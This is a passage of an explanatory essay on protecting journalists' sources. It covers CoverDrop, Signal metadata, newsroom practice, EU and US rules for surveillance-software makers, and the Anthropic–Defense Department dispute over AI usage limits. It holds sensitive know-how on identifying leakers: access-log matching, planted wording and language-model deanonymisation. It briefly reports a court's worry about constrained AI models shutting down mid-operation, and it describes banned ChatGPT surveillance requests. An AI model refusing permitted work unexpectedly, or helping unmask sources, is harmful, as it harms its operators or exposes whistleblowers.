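CoverDrop adds padding, mixing and cover traffic to an ordinary news app. Its Cambridge University designers began with workshops at British news organisations, which taught them that whistleblowers had no secure way to make first contact. Newsrooms moved sources to safer channels later, when it could already be too late, according to *CoverDrop* (2022). *The Guardian* first deployed a revised version in April 2025 and rolled it out that June as Secure Messaging. If the engineer uses it to report the lead:

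1. She writes a message in the app, which compresses it and pads it to a fixed size. About 800 characters usually fit.
2. The app encrypts the message for the journalist she has chosen, then again for the CoverNode, a server on the newspaper's premises.
3. The app puts the message in a queue of eight, in place of a dummy. Every reader's app has the same queue, normally full of dummies.
4. After she closes the app, it waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. Every other reader's app does the same.
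5. The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, throws away the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch. It adds new dummies so that the batch is always the same size.
6. The journalists' computers download the whole batch and try to decrypt every message. Only the one she chose succeeds.

Every reader's app downloads the same batches of replies. An observer can see that the engineer's phone sent two messages after she read the news, but every other reader's phone did too.

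The cover traffic uses little data. A reader who opens the app twice a day sends four messages of about 800 bytes each, or roughly 3 kilobytes in total. Hugenroth and colleagues estimate that a reader downloads at most 500 kilobytes a day, comparable to one news story with pictures. In their example, five million daily users send up to 850,000 messages an hour, including 50 to 100 real ones. A message waits at the CoverNode for an average of 17 to 30 minutes.

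*The Guardian*'s real audience is smaller. It reported one million daily app users in September 2025, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips*. Tobitt also reports that a message can take up to an hour to arrive. This delay is workable for a first conversation but awkward for a long one.

CoverDrop doesn't accept files, and its traffic pattern would make them impractical anyway. At four messages a day, each with 512 bytes of content, a 10-megabyte scan of the lead report would take more than 13 years to send. The journalist would have to ask the engineer to mail a paper copy or use SecureDrop.

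The app also protects sources whose phones are seized. Every reader's app creates an encrypted file of the same size, whether or not the reader ever contacts a journalist, so having the file doesn't show that someone is a source. On phones with a suitable security chip, a source's file has a passphrase of three words from a list of 7,776, which gives about 470 billion combinations. The chip limits an attacker to about one guess a second, so trying them all would take more than 14,000 years.

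This protection can fail if someone secretly copies the phone twice and compares the files. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that the owner would notice the first seizure and reset the phone. They warn that CoverDrop offers only limited protection against spyware, which can record the screen as the source types. The source also has to trust the newspaper, because whoever controls the CoverNode's keys could find out which phones sent real messages.

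Luke Hoyland, who leads the developers working with *The Guardian*'s investigations team, told Tobitt that the system had led to "so many stories", some on the front page, and that its tips were far better than those from any other platform. The newspaper gave no examples, because they might help identify the sources. His account is evidence that people can use the system and that journalists find it valuable, but it can't show how well the system hides sources, since a source whom investigators never identified would leave no public trace.

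Outside reviews of CoverDrop have mostly examined its software. A security company reviewed reference versions of the phone apps in January and February 2024, before *The Guardian* deployed the system, according to Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop*. No published test has measured whether someone watching real readers' traffic can tell which readers are sources.

Where a source lives also matters. Hoyland said that many tips came from the United States and Australia, although the app is most popular in Britain and Europe, and that quite a lot of people were probably downloading it to contact the newspaper. Such a person has fewer ordinary users to blend in with. If the engineer's phone first connected to the app's servers on the evening she printed the lead report, the date could be a clue even though her messages looked like everyone else's. She would be safer if she had already been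 using the app to read the news for a year.

The developers couldn't test the app on real whistleblowers, so they asked staff to pretend to be sources in an invented story. The testers thought a "secure inbox" sounded insecure, so the developers renamed it a "secure message vault". They also made getting started slightly inconvenient, to discourage spam.

Other newsrooms can use the code for free, but as of March 2026 none was known to have done so. A local newspaper with 300 daily app users could hide a source only among those 300 people, and it would still need a secure server and staff to run it.

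### Signal

Journalists interviewed by Hugenroth and colleagues preferred Signal for digital conversations with sources. The organisation behind the app stores very little data that investigators can demand later, but the app doesn't hide that someone is using it.

Signal's responses to legal demands have barely changed in a decade. In 2016 it answered a subpoena about two phone numbers, only one of which had an account. It handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected to the service, according to The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016). In October 2026 a grand jury in Washington asked about four numbers. Again only one had an account, and Signal gave the same two facts, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

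Investigators have often asked Signal for more data than it keeps. Signal has published demands for users' names, contacts and call records, including one that came with a nondisclosure order. Signal's *Government Requests* (2026) explains that the service can't hand over data it never had. Not having the data protects sources better than a promise to fight subpoenas in court, because a company can lose that fight.

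Even two dates can help an investigator who has a list of suspects. Suppose 25 of the 40 employees who opened the lead report have Signal accounts, and the engineer created hers in the week she printed it. If the other 24 joined at random times over the past five years, or 260 weeks, the expected number who joined in the same week is 24 / 260, or 0.09, so her sign-up date would make her stand out. According to Signal, prosecutors used another grand jury subpoena to request exactly these two dates for 37 phone numbers, though that doesn't show why they wanted them. A source who installed Signal long before needing it would avoid this problem.

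Signal's sealed sender feature hides the sender's identity from the app's server. This is useful against a subpoena for stored data, but someone who controlled or watched the server could still link people through their delivery receipts.

Delivery receipts can leak information to outsiders too. *Careless Whisper* (2024) reports that the time a receipt takes to return can reveal roughly where a phone is and whether it is on wifi or a mobile network. Each of a person's linked devices sends its own receipt. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* reports that an attacker can trigger receipts on WhatsApp and Signal without the target noticing, and often enough to build a long-term profile. Signal did not appear to protect its users better than WhatsApp.

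Delivery receipts in messaging apps could be a problem for reporters who publish a phone number for tips. An attacker might use the receipts to detect when a reporter's phone switched from wifi to a mobile network, and infer that the reporter had left the office. The attacker could then compare the times with a suspected source's movements, though the receipts wouldn't reveal whom the reporter met.

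In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had produced computer-checked proofs that the software behind Signal's one-to-one chats has important encryption properties. The proofs make it less likely that a flaw would let someone read the engineer's messages, but they don't cover Signal's servers or who can see that she sent messages.

Investigators have obtained Signal messages from phones. Setting messages to disappear helps, because text deleted from a phone can't be taken from it, but this doesn't necessarily hide that two people were in contact. The FBI still found Aurelio Perez-Lugones's chat with Hannah Natanson on his phone.

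### Protecting a source from their employer

No messaging tool can remove the log entry created when the engineer opened the lead report. Photographing the screen instead of printing avoids a print record, but the agency still has a record of who opened the file. A newsroom can help only by giving good advice early and by publishing the story in a way that doesn't help the agency narrow the list of people who opened the report.

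Sources need advice on protecting their anonymity before they make contact. In 2020, dozens of news organisations had pages explaining how to send them tips, but *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) found that these pages focused on what makes a good tip and which channels to use. None appeared to help people work out their anonymity set (the group of people who could plausibly be the source) or how to enlarge it. The *New York Times* page listed Signal, WhatsApp, email and post without explaining metadata.

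A good tips page carries a warning not to open it on a work device or network. An address like newspaper.org/tips reveals less than tips.newspaper.org, because encryption usually hides which page of a website someone visits but not the website's name. The page should also have no trackers and work in Tor Browser without running code.

Once the engineer has made contact, the reporter can ask her how many others saw the report, whether she had a work reason to open it, and whether she printed it. If only 40 people have opened it, waiting to publish may help, though people may be drinking the water in the meantime. If the agency circulates the report more widely and 300 people have opened it by the time the story appears, the agency can no longer limit its search to the first 40, unless the story contains a detail from an early draft.

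Newsrooms can also avoid publishing the original file or showing it to anyone, since even a mark like the crease in Reality Winner's document can be a clue. A reporter who needs a comment from the water agency can describe the findings without sending the pages. Software can remove hidden data from a file. The SecureDrop team is building one such tool, Dangerzone, into its software, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming*.

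Cleaning a file doesn't remove clues in the wording. Suppose an agency varies the wording of 11 details in a memo so that each of its 2,000 employees gets a unique copy. A newspaper with one copy can't tell which details vary. With copies from two employees, it would typically notice five or six that differ. The others would match, and quoting them would still narrow the possible sources to about 30 to 60 employees. Paraphrasing the whole memo is safer, as long as the reporter also changes or leaves out the planted details.

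Paraphrasing doesn't hide facts from a language model that can search internal files, so a reporter may have to leave some facts out or find another source for them. For example, if lead test results also appear in a regulator's public file, citing that file gives the source's agency less reason to search its own logs. Descriptions of the source need the same care.

Withholding details that could identify a source makes stories less convincing. Readers have good reason to trust a photographed document more than a paraphrase, and a named department more than "a person familiar with the matter". An editor has to weigh how much each detail adds to a story's credibility against how many people it would rule out as the source.

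Another approach is to find colleagues who know the same thing. Psst.org, a whistleblower support service, lets employees deposit information in an encrypted digital safe and can match it with concerns from others at the same organisation. It received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees used a test version of the safe, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. If three of the engineer's colleagues reported the same lead results, she would no longer have to be first or act alone. The employer could still find each of them in its logs, and a match could take a long time.

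### Methods that still work against each defence

None of these defences deletes an employer's access logs or stops insider-threat software from monitoring staff. The table lists the other main ways sources can still be identified.

| Defence | What it removes or blurs | Methods it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Contact records at phone and email companies | Noticing Tor use on a small network; matching traffic at both ends of Tor |
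| CoverDrop | Which of the app's users sent a message | Spyware; checking who installed the app recently |
| Mix network | The link in timing between sender and recipient | Checking who uses the network at all; searching devices |
| Signal | Message content; stored records of contacts | Live traffic analysis; searching either person's phone |
| Cleaning or retyping a file | Hidden data; marks on the page | Matching the facts or exact wording to internal files |
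| Paraphrasing and leaving out details | Writing style; planted wording; personal clues | Contact records; matching the remaining facts |

Sources often switch between these tools during one story. Reporters at *The Guardian* frequently ask people who write through SecureDrop to move to Signal, and after a few messages on CoverDrop they may suggest Signal or a phone call. Switching makes it easier to check facts and build trust, and a journalist usually has to learn who the source is eventually to verify the story. But if the engineer makes an ordinary call after first writing through CoverDrop, her phone company will have a record of her contact with the reporter, which CoverDrop had helped her avoid.

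## What the law requires of developers and sellers

Companies that build or sell pattern-detection systems have legal duties, but as of December 2026 few of these duties would stop a customer from using such a system to find a source. The European Union has the most detailed rules, though many of the relevant ones don't apply yet. Other laws that limit the state's access to journalists' data mainly bind governments rather than their suppliers.

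### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, puts most duties on a system's provider. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. An employer that builds a leak-detection tool for its own offices can therefore be a provider.

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

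Suppose a company sells the water agency software for detecting stolen files, and a manager uses it to find out who spoke to a reporter about the lead in the water. That is misuse the company could easily have foreseen. If the company had advertised the software in its brochure as a way to find employees who talk to the press, the same search would be an intended use.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. They have to identify the risks of intended use, evaluate those of foreseeable misuse, and check data collected after the sale for new risks. The duty covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a company could design its software to require a second officer's approval before anyone searches for a journalist's number.

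The law is less clear about how much a provider must do about misuse. One clause ties protective measures to the risks of intended use, so a company that wanted to do little would rely on it. Another clause calls for reducing all the risks the provider has evaluated, as far as technically feasible.

The act would probably treat the kinds of system that matter for sources as follows.

| System | Probable status |
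|---|---|
| Software that profiles people for police during a criminal investigation | High-risk |
| Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence for police | High-risk |
| Software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour | High-risk |
| Software that predicts who will commit a crime solely from a personal profile | Banned since February 2025 |
| A fixed rule that a person wrote, such as an alert after 200 printed pages | Probably not an AI system |
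| A model that researchers build and use only for scientific research | Outside the act |

The ban does not cover software that helps people assess a suspect if verifiable facts already link that person to a crime. Police who use AI to compare the 40 readers of a leaked file would probably argue that the access log provides such facts. Comparing two lists by hand, which was enough in many of the documented cases, does not involve an AI system.

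A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which roughly means using personal data to automatically evaluate their behaviour, movements or other characteristics. Software that only draws a chart of who phoned whom might qualify, but it would not if it also ranked those people by suspicion.

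The act also excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. It would therefore not cover a model like SKYNET if a European intelligence agency ran it. A police force investigating a leak as a crime would not automatically get this exemption, but many of the leaks that governments pursue hardest involve intelligence agencies.

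The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for policing and workplace monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the act therefore does not require a company selling insider-threat software in Europe to consider misuse.

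The same amendments include a much stronger rule about foreseeable misuse. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned the sale of some systems that can make sexual images of real people without their consent, even if the provider never intended that use. The ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. No equivalent ban covers systems that foreseeably expose journalists' sources.

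### Export controls

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. It also covers cyber-surveillance items, which are dual-use items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems (Cassidy Levy Kent, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters*). Software can meet the definition by analysing data that someone else collected.

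Some of these items are on a control list, and exporting them always requires authorisation. One entry covers software specially designed for law enforcement. To fall under it, the software must search communications or metadata that a phone or internet company delivers through a dedicated police connection, and then map a target's relationships or track their movements. Contact chaining is one way to map relationships.

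For items not on the list, Article 5 of the regulation requires exporters to get authorisation if the authorities tell them that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters who learn through their own checks that an item is intended for such uses must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.

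The European Commission explained these duties in guidelines published in October 2024. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch-all controls* notes that they are not legally binding on exporters. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, complained that the definition of "specially designed" in an earlier draft would have covered anything "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. In the final version, an item meets the definition only if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design, though it may have other uses.

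General analytics software will therefore usually fall outside the definition. A graph database that banks use to find fraud was not designed mainly for covert surveillance, even if someone could also use it to find a reporter's source. Adding a component specially designed to find the new phones of people who had switched numbers could change that, because Mondaq's *EU's new export due diligence guidelines* reports that exporters of parts must also make checks.

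The guidelines also treat purely commercial uses, including network security, as generally not posing these risks. A company could therefore probably export insider-threat software, even though its customers might use it to find whistleblowers. The definition also excludes cameras that film people in public places, so it would not cover those in a system like Henan's.

The United States controls the same kind of police software as the EU because both base their control lists on an agreement among exporting countries. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has considered human rights when deciding on most export licences. But this review applies only when a product needs a licence, and companies can export ordinary analytics software to most buyers without one.

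The department can also restrict almost all American exports to a named organisation, as it did in 2019 with police bodies in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where authorities detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In July 2024 it proposed requiring licences for many more exports to police and security agencies in certain countries, but it had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. US law has no direct equivalent of Article 5 for human-rights abuses.

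### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. Under them, companies should look for ways their business might harm people's rights, act on what they find, and report on it. They distinguish three degrees of involvement in a harm.

- **Causing:** The company's own actions do the harm. ByteDance's employees did this when they used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. A company in this position should stop and help repair the harm.
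- **Contributing:** The company helps or encourages someone else to do it, for example by setting up a police force's software to search for reporters' numbers. The company should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help repair it.
- **Being directly linked:** A customer does harm with the company's product, but the company has not contributed. The company should use its influence on the customer and consider ending the relationship. The principles do not expect it to compensate the victims.

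A company's role can shift over time from being linked to a harm to contributing to it. John Ruggie, who led the drafting, argued that this may happen when a company knows about a continuing harm and does little about it. A software company that keeps sending updates to a police force after learning that it hunts journalists' sources would have a weak case that it was only linked to the harm.

The principles are not binding law, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking them. Governments can turn parts of them into law, as France did in 2017 for its largest companies.

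### Cisco v. Doe

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. In 2011 some of its members sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, for allegedly helping build a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. According to their complaint, as summarised in the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco's engineers designed the system partly in California, and it identified individual believers from patterns in their internet activity. The plaintiffs said that Chinese officials then used this information while torturing people to make them give up their beliefs.

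No court has tested these allegations at trial, and Cisco has long denied customising its products for repression. Associated Press journalists found company documents that support some of the allegations. In a 2008 presentation, Cisco said its products could identify more than 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web, according to Sherman (2026) in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*.

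Cisco won on 23 June 2026. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue under it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this power belongs to Congress and that such cases nearly always risk interfering with foreign policy. The ruling meant that nobody could sue for the main violations, so the plaintiffs could not sue Cisco for helping with them.

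One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the Act does not cover people who only help the torturer.

The court did not decide whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had shut out nearly all future victims and overruled a 2004 precedent without admitting it. The title of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* is a slight overstatement, since export controls still apply. But the decision removes the main way for foreign victims to sue technology companies in federal court. It also removes the bargaining power that had led some earlier defendants to settle for millions of dollars. Congress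 could restore both by passing a law.

### Amesys and Nexa

French law allows criminal charges against a company for complicity in torture, so cases there do not depend on judges creating a new right to sue. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Libya technology for intercepting and analysing communications. Human-rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, accusing Amesys of helping Muammar Gaddafi's government find and torture opponents.

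A second complaint, in 2017, concerned sales to Egypt by Nexa Technologies, which former Amesys managers ran. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances*, Nexa's product Cerebro could follow a target's electronic communications in real time, starting from an email address or phone number. Tracing a person's communications from an identifier like this is close to the first step of contact chaining.

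In June 2021 investigating judges charged four executives of Amesys and Nexa, according to *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021) by FIDH, one of the groups that filed the complaints. The judges charged Nexa that October. In France, such charges come early in a case, and a court can cancel them before trial. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal cancelled the charges against two Amesys employees but upheld those against Amesys and its executives, FIDH's *France* (2022) reports.

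In April 2025, about 14 years after the first complaint, TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* still listed the Libyan case at the indictment stage. The proceedings show that French judges will investigate a surveillance company over what its customers did, but not yet that a court will convict one.

### A contact-graph tool sold to a foreign police force

Suppose a company in Lyon develops a tool that builds an interaction graph from phone records and ranks the phones most likely to have replaced one that went silent. In December 2026 it sells the tool to the police of a country outside the EU that has jailed journalists. The police use it to find the new phone of an official who told a reporter about bribery.

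The AI Act does not cover this sale, because the company does not sell the tool in the EU or supply it for use there. If the company sold the same tool to French police for criminal investigations, it would probably be a high-risk profiling system. The company would then have to evaluate foreseeable misuse, though only from December 2027.

Export rules cover the foreign sale, but how they apply depends on how the tool gets its data. If it receives phone records through a dedicated police connection to the phone companies, it is probably on the control list, and the company would then need authorisation to export it. If officers upload the records themselves, the tool may not be on the list. It could still be a cyber-surveillance item, because the company designed it to identify people without their knowledge.

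In that case, the company must notify the authorities if it is aware that the police intend to use the tool for repression. Under the Commission's guidelines, the possibility of misuse does not count as awareness, but the company can't avoid awareness by refusing to check. The country's record of jailing journalists would be a reason to ask more questions but might not trigger the duty to notify. The AI Act, which requires companies to consider foreseeable misuse, does not cover this sale. The export rules do, but under them foreseeable misuse is usually not enough to trigger a duty.

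Under the UN principles, the police cause the harm to the official, and the company is at least directly linked to it. The company contributes to the harm if its staff helped the police search for the reporter's contacts. French prosecutors could also investigate the company for complicity if the police tortured the official and the company had knowingly helped. If the official only lost their job, there might be no crime for the company to be complicit in.

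The results change with the product and the seller's country.

| Sale to the foreign police force | AI Act | Export rules | Lawsuit or prosecution over torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company, tool connected to phone companies | Does not apply | Authorisation required | Possible in France |
| French company, police upload the records | Does not apply | Must notify if aware of intended repression | Possible in France |
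| French company, general graph software | Does not apply | Usually no duty | Possible in France, but knowing help is harder to prove |
| US company, tool connected to phone companies | Does not apply | Licence usually required | Alien Tort Statute claim barred by *Cisco* |
| US company, general graph software | Does not apply | Usually no licence | Alien Tort Statute claim barred by *Cisco* |

In the last case, the company can usually make the sale without asking any authority or checking how the police treat journalists, unless the buyer is under US sanctions or other restrictions. The UN principles still call for such a check, but the company could ignore them without breaking the law.

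## What developers should answer for

A company may have a moral duty to ask whether a foreign police force will use its graph software against journalists, even if the law allows the sale without asking. The strength of that duty depends largely on how foreseeable the misuse is. Almost any tool that finds patterns in records could help to expose a source, so the possibility of misuse alone can't determine how strong the duty is.

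### What makes misuse foreseeable

Foreseeability has four parts: how likely repressive use is, how severe the harm would be, how much the tool adds to what investigators could do anyway, and how much control the developer keeps. Likelihood and added ability can go into one rough estimate:

extra sources exposed per year = p × n × (q₁ − q₀)

Here p is the chance that a customer uses the tool to look for sources, and n is the number of leak investigations such a customer runs in a year. The chance of finding the source is q₁ with the tool and q₀ without it.

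Suppose p is 20 percent and n is 10. If access logs alone identify the source half the time and the tool raises this to 60 percent, one sale exposes an extra 0.2 sources a year on average. If the logs rarely help because reporters paraphrase everything, the tool might raise the chance from 5 to 55 percent, and the same sale would expose one extra source a year on average.

Developers should separately estimate how many innocent people would become suspects. If the tool adds two false leads to each investigation, the expected number is 0.2 × 10 × 2, or four people a year, even if the tool never finds a source whom investigators would otherwise have missed.

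Developers often have some evidence of how likely misuse is before they sell. The Henan police wrote in their tender that they wanted to track journalists, so every company that read it knew. A hospital that wants software to detect billing fraud is much less concerning, although it could still use the software to identify a nurse who talks to the press. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how severe the harm would be. A 5 percent chance of misuse may be tolerable if an exposed source would lose a job, but not if the police would torture them.

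A tool can make anonymous people much easier to identify without using a new method. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models identify anonymous writers from the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. At up to $4 per attempt, investigating 1,000 anonymous accounts costs at most $4,000. A detective who spent three hours on each account at $50 an hour would cost $150,000.

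The control a developer keeps after release determines what it can do about harm and when, though not how bad the harm is. A company that runs the software on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. One that hands over a copy may never learn how the customer uses it, and a researcher who publishes a method can't take it back. Developers who will have less control later therefore need to do more before release.

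### Why developers might share responsibility

Developers are paid to choose what their systems flag. Someone who trains a model on past leakers' computer logs decides whether an employee who reported fraud to a newspaper counts as an example of a threat. The customer may see only a list of names and scores. Often only the developer knows how the model was tested and which groups it tends to flag wrongly. SKYNET's designers, for example, could have known that it tended to flag reporters wrongly.

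Many people profit from a surveillance system, including the maker of its chips and the landlord of its data centre, and it would be strange to blame them all equally. Responsibility can instead depend on how specific each contribution was. The company that labelled leakers made decisions about them, while the chip maker did not. The case for holding developers responsible is therefore strong for purpose-built systems and weaker for general ones.

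Another argument is that sources can't consent to these systems or object to them. An employee may have signed a monitoring notice, but a reporter's mother has not agreed to let anyone analyse her calls. Criminal suspects don't consent to investigations either, but a judge can consider their interests, and they can eventually challenge the evidence. Nobody represents sources when a software company negotiates with a police force, and a source may never learn that the software flagged them.

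This second argument supports stronger courts and notification rules at least as much as duties for developers. A developer may be the last outsider able to object when a customer can search for a source without anyone's approval, but could reasonably do less if a judge had to approve every such search.

### General methods and legitimate uses

Developers can reply that their methods are general. The triplet loss that helped recognise phone users also trains face-recognition systems, and a random forest can be used to look for couriers or to predict crop yields. It would be unreasonable to hold the inventor of either method responsible for all its uses.

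The underlying mathematics has many uses, which is a good argument against restricting it, but most customers buy a finished product. It connects to phone records, has a screen for entering a target's number and comes with an engineer who helps set it up. Each of these additions makes the product less general and gives the seller more information about what the customer wants.

The tools that can expose sources also catch spies and thieves. AT&T, for example, matched phone accounts by their contacts to stop fraud. An insider-threat system that stops someone from selling weapons designs to a foreign state may prevent more harm than it causes. A developer who refused all such work would give up these benefits.

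Critics can accept the benefits and still ask for a narrower product. Filtering out contacts with inspectors general would help, but no design can fully separate whistleblowers from thieves when both leave the same log entries. The remaining protection has to come from rules about who sees an alert and what they may do with it. A developer can build some of those rules into the software, but the customer has to follow them.

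### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Two other objections are that a buyer refused by one company will just go to another, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use surveillance. A dispute in 2026 tested both objections. It began with a contract between the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

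The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

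The department argued that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. On this view, the restriction was unnecessary because the law already limits surveillance, and risky because a company might interpret it too broadly during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working.

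Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael was worried about, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

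Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, but the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department also formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the formal designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts.

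On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of two designations, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

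The judges in Washington interpreted a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they held the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and that other suppliers would now have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

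On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar pro-government rulings.

### Whether refusal changes anything

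The dispute gives the "someone else will sell it" argument some support. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day the deadline passed. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", but the contract contains limits on surveillance.

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a clause added on 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". The clause also covers data bought from commercial sellers. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

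Outsiders disagree about how much this protects anyone. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's early claims about the deal "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) objected that the public cannot check them. The new clause is clearer than the original wording, but it applies "consistent with applicable laws" and only to intentional use, so people could still argue over whether it bars monitoring that the law permits.

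Refusal therefore sent the sale to another company, but the buyer still had to accept conditions. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If several suppliers insist on similar limits, a customer has fewer ways to avoid them. This is more likely to work for the most capable models, which only a few companies make, than for a program that charts phone calls. Someone who thinks it wrong to help hunt for sources can also decline even if the hunt will go ahead anyway.

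The argument about elected governments is harder to answer. Voters can't remove company executives, who can change their rules whenever they like. In a democracy, it is uncomfortable for a private firm to decide which lawful operations the state may carry out. Amodei partly accepted this point in an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), where he called on Congress to set limits itself.

Still, a company that declines to sell something isn't governing, and as Lin observes, the department could choose another supplier. The government's own judgement also deserves less trust in leak investigations than in most operations, because officials may be looking for the person who embarrassed them. US prosecutors can subpoena a reporter's call list without a judge's prior approval, so a promise to use a tool lawfully gives sources little protection. The objection has almost no force when the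 customer is a government that nobody can vote out.

Neither company wrote its limits with journalists in mind. Anthropic's terms restricted "mass" surveillance, so they might not have covered a search for the one person who leaked a document. OpenAI's clause isn't restricted to mass surveillance, but both companies' limits protect only Americans, not foreigners such as the Al Jazeera bureau chief whom SKYNET flagged. Both contracts are with the Defense Department, while the FBI, part of the Justice Department, runs most federal leak investigations.

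### Policies for ordinary customers

The rules for ordinary customers cover more people. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking someone's location or communications without consent. Google's policy on generative AI and Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services also prohibit tracking people without consent. But in February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

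Rules based on consent are better suited to police tracking a reporter than to an employer searching its own files, because most employees have signed something their employer would call consent. OpenAI's reported search for leakers among its own staff shows that one company can write the policy, run the model and be the customer.

OpenAI has published several reports on enforcing its rules. One of them, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), describes how the company banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to join human-rights protests and passed the results to Chinese authorities.

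OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes later bans. One banned user wanted help with a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected to the Uyghur minority. Another asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, which is close to asking who a journalist's source is. The model returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names.

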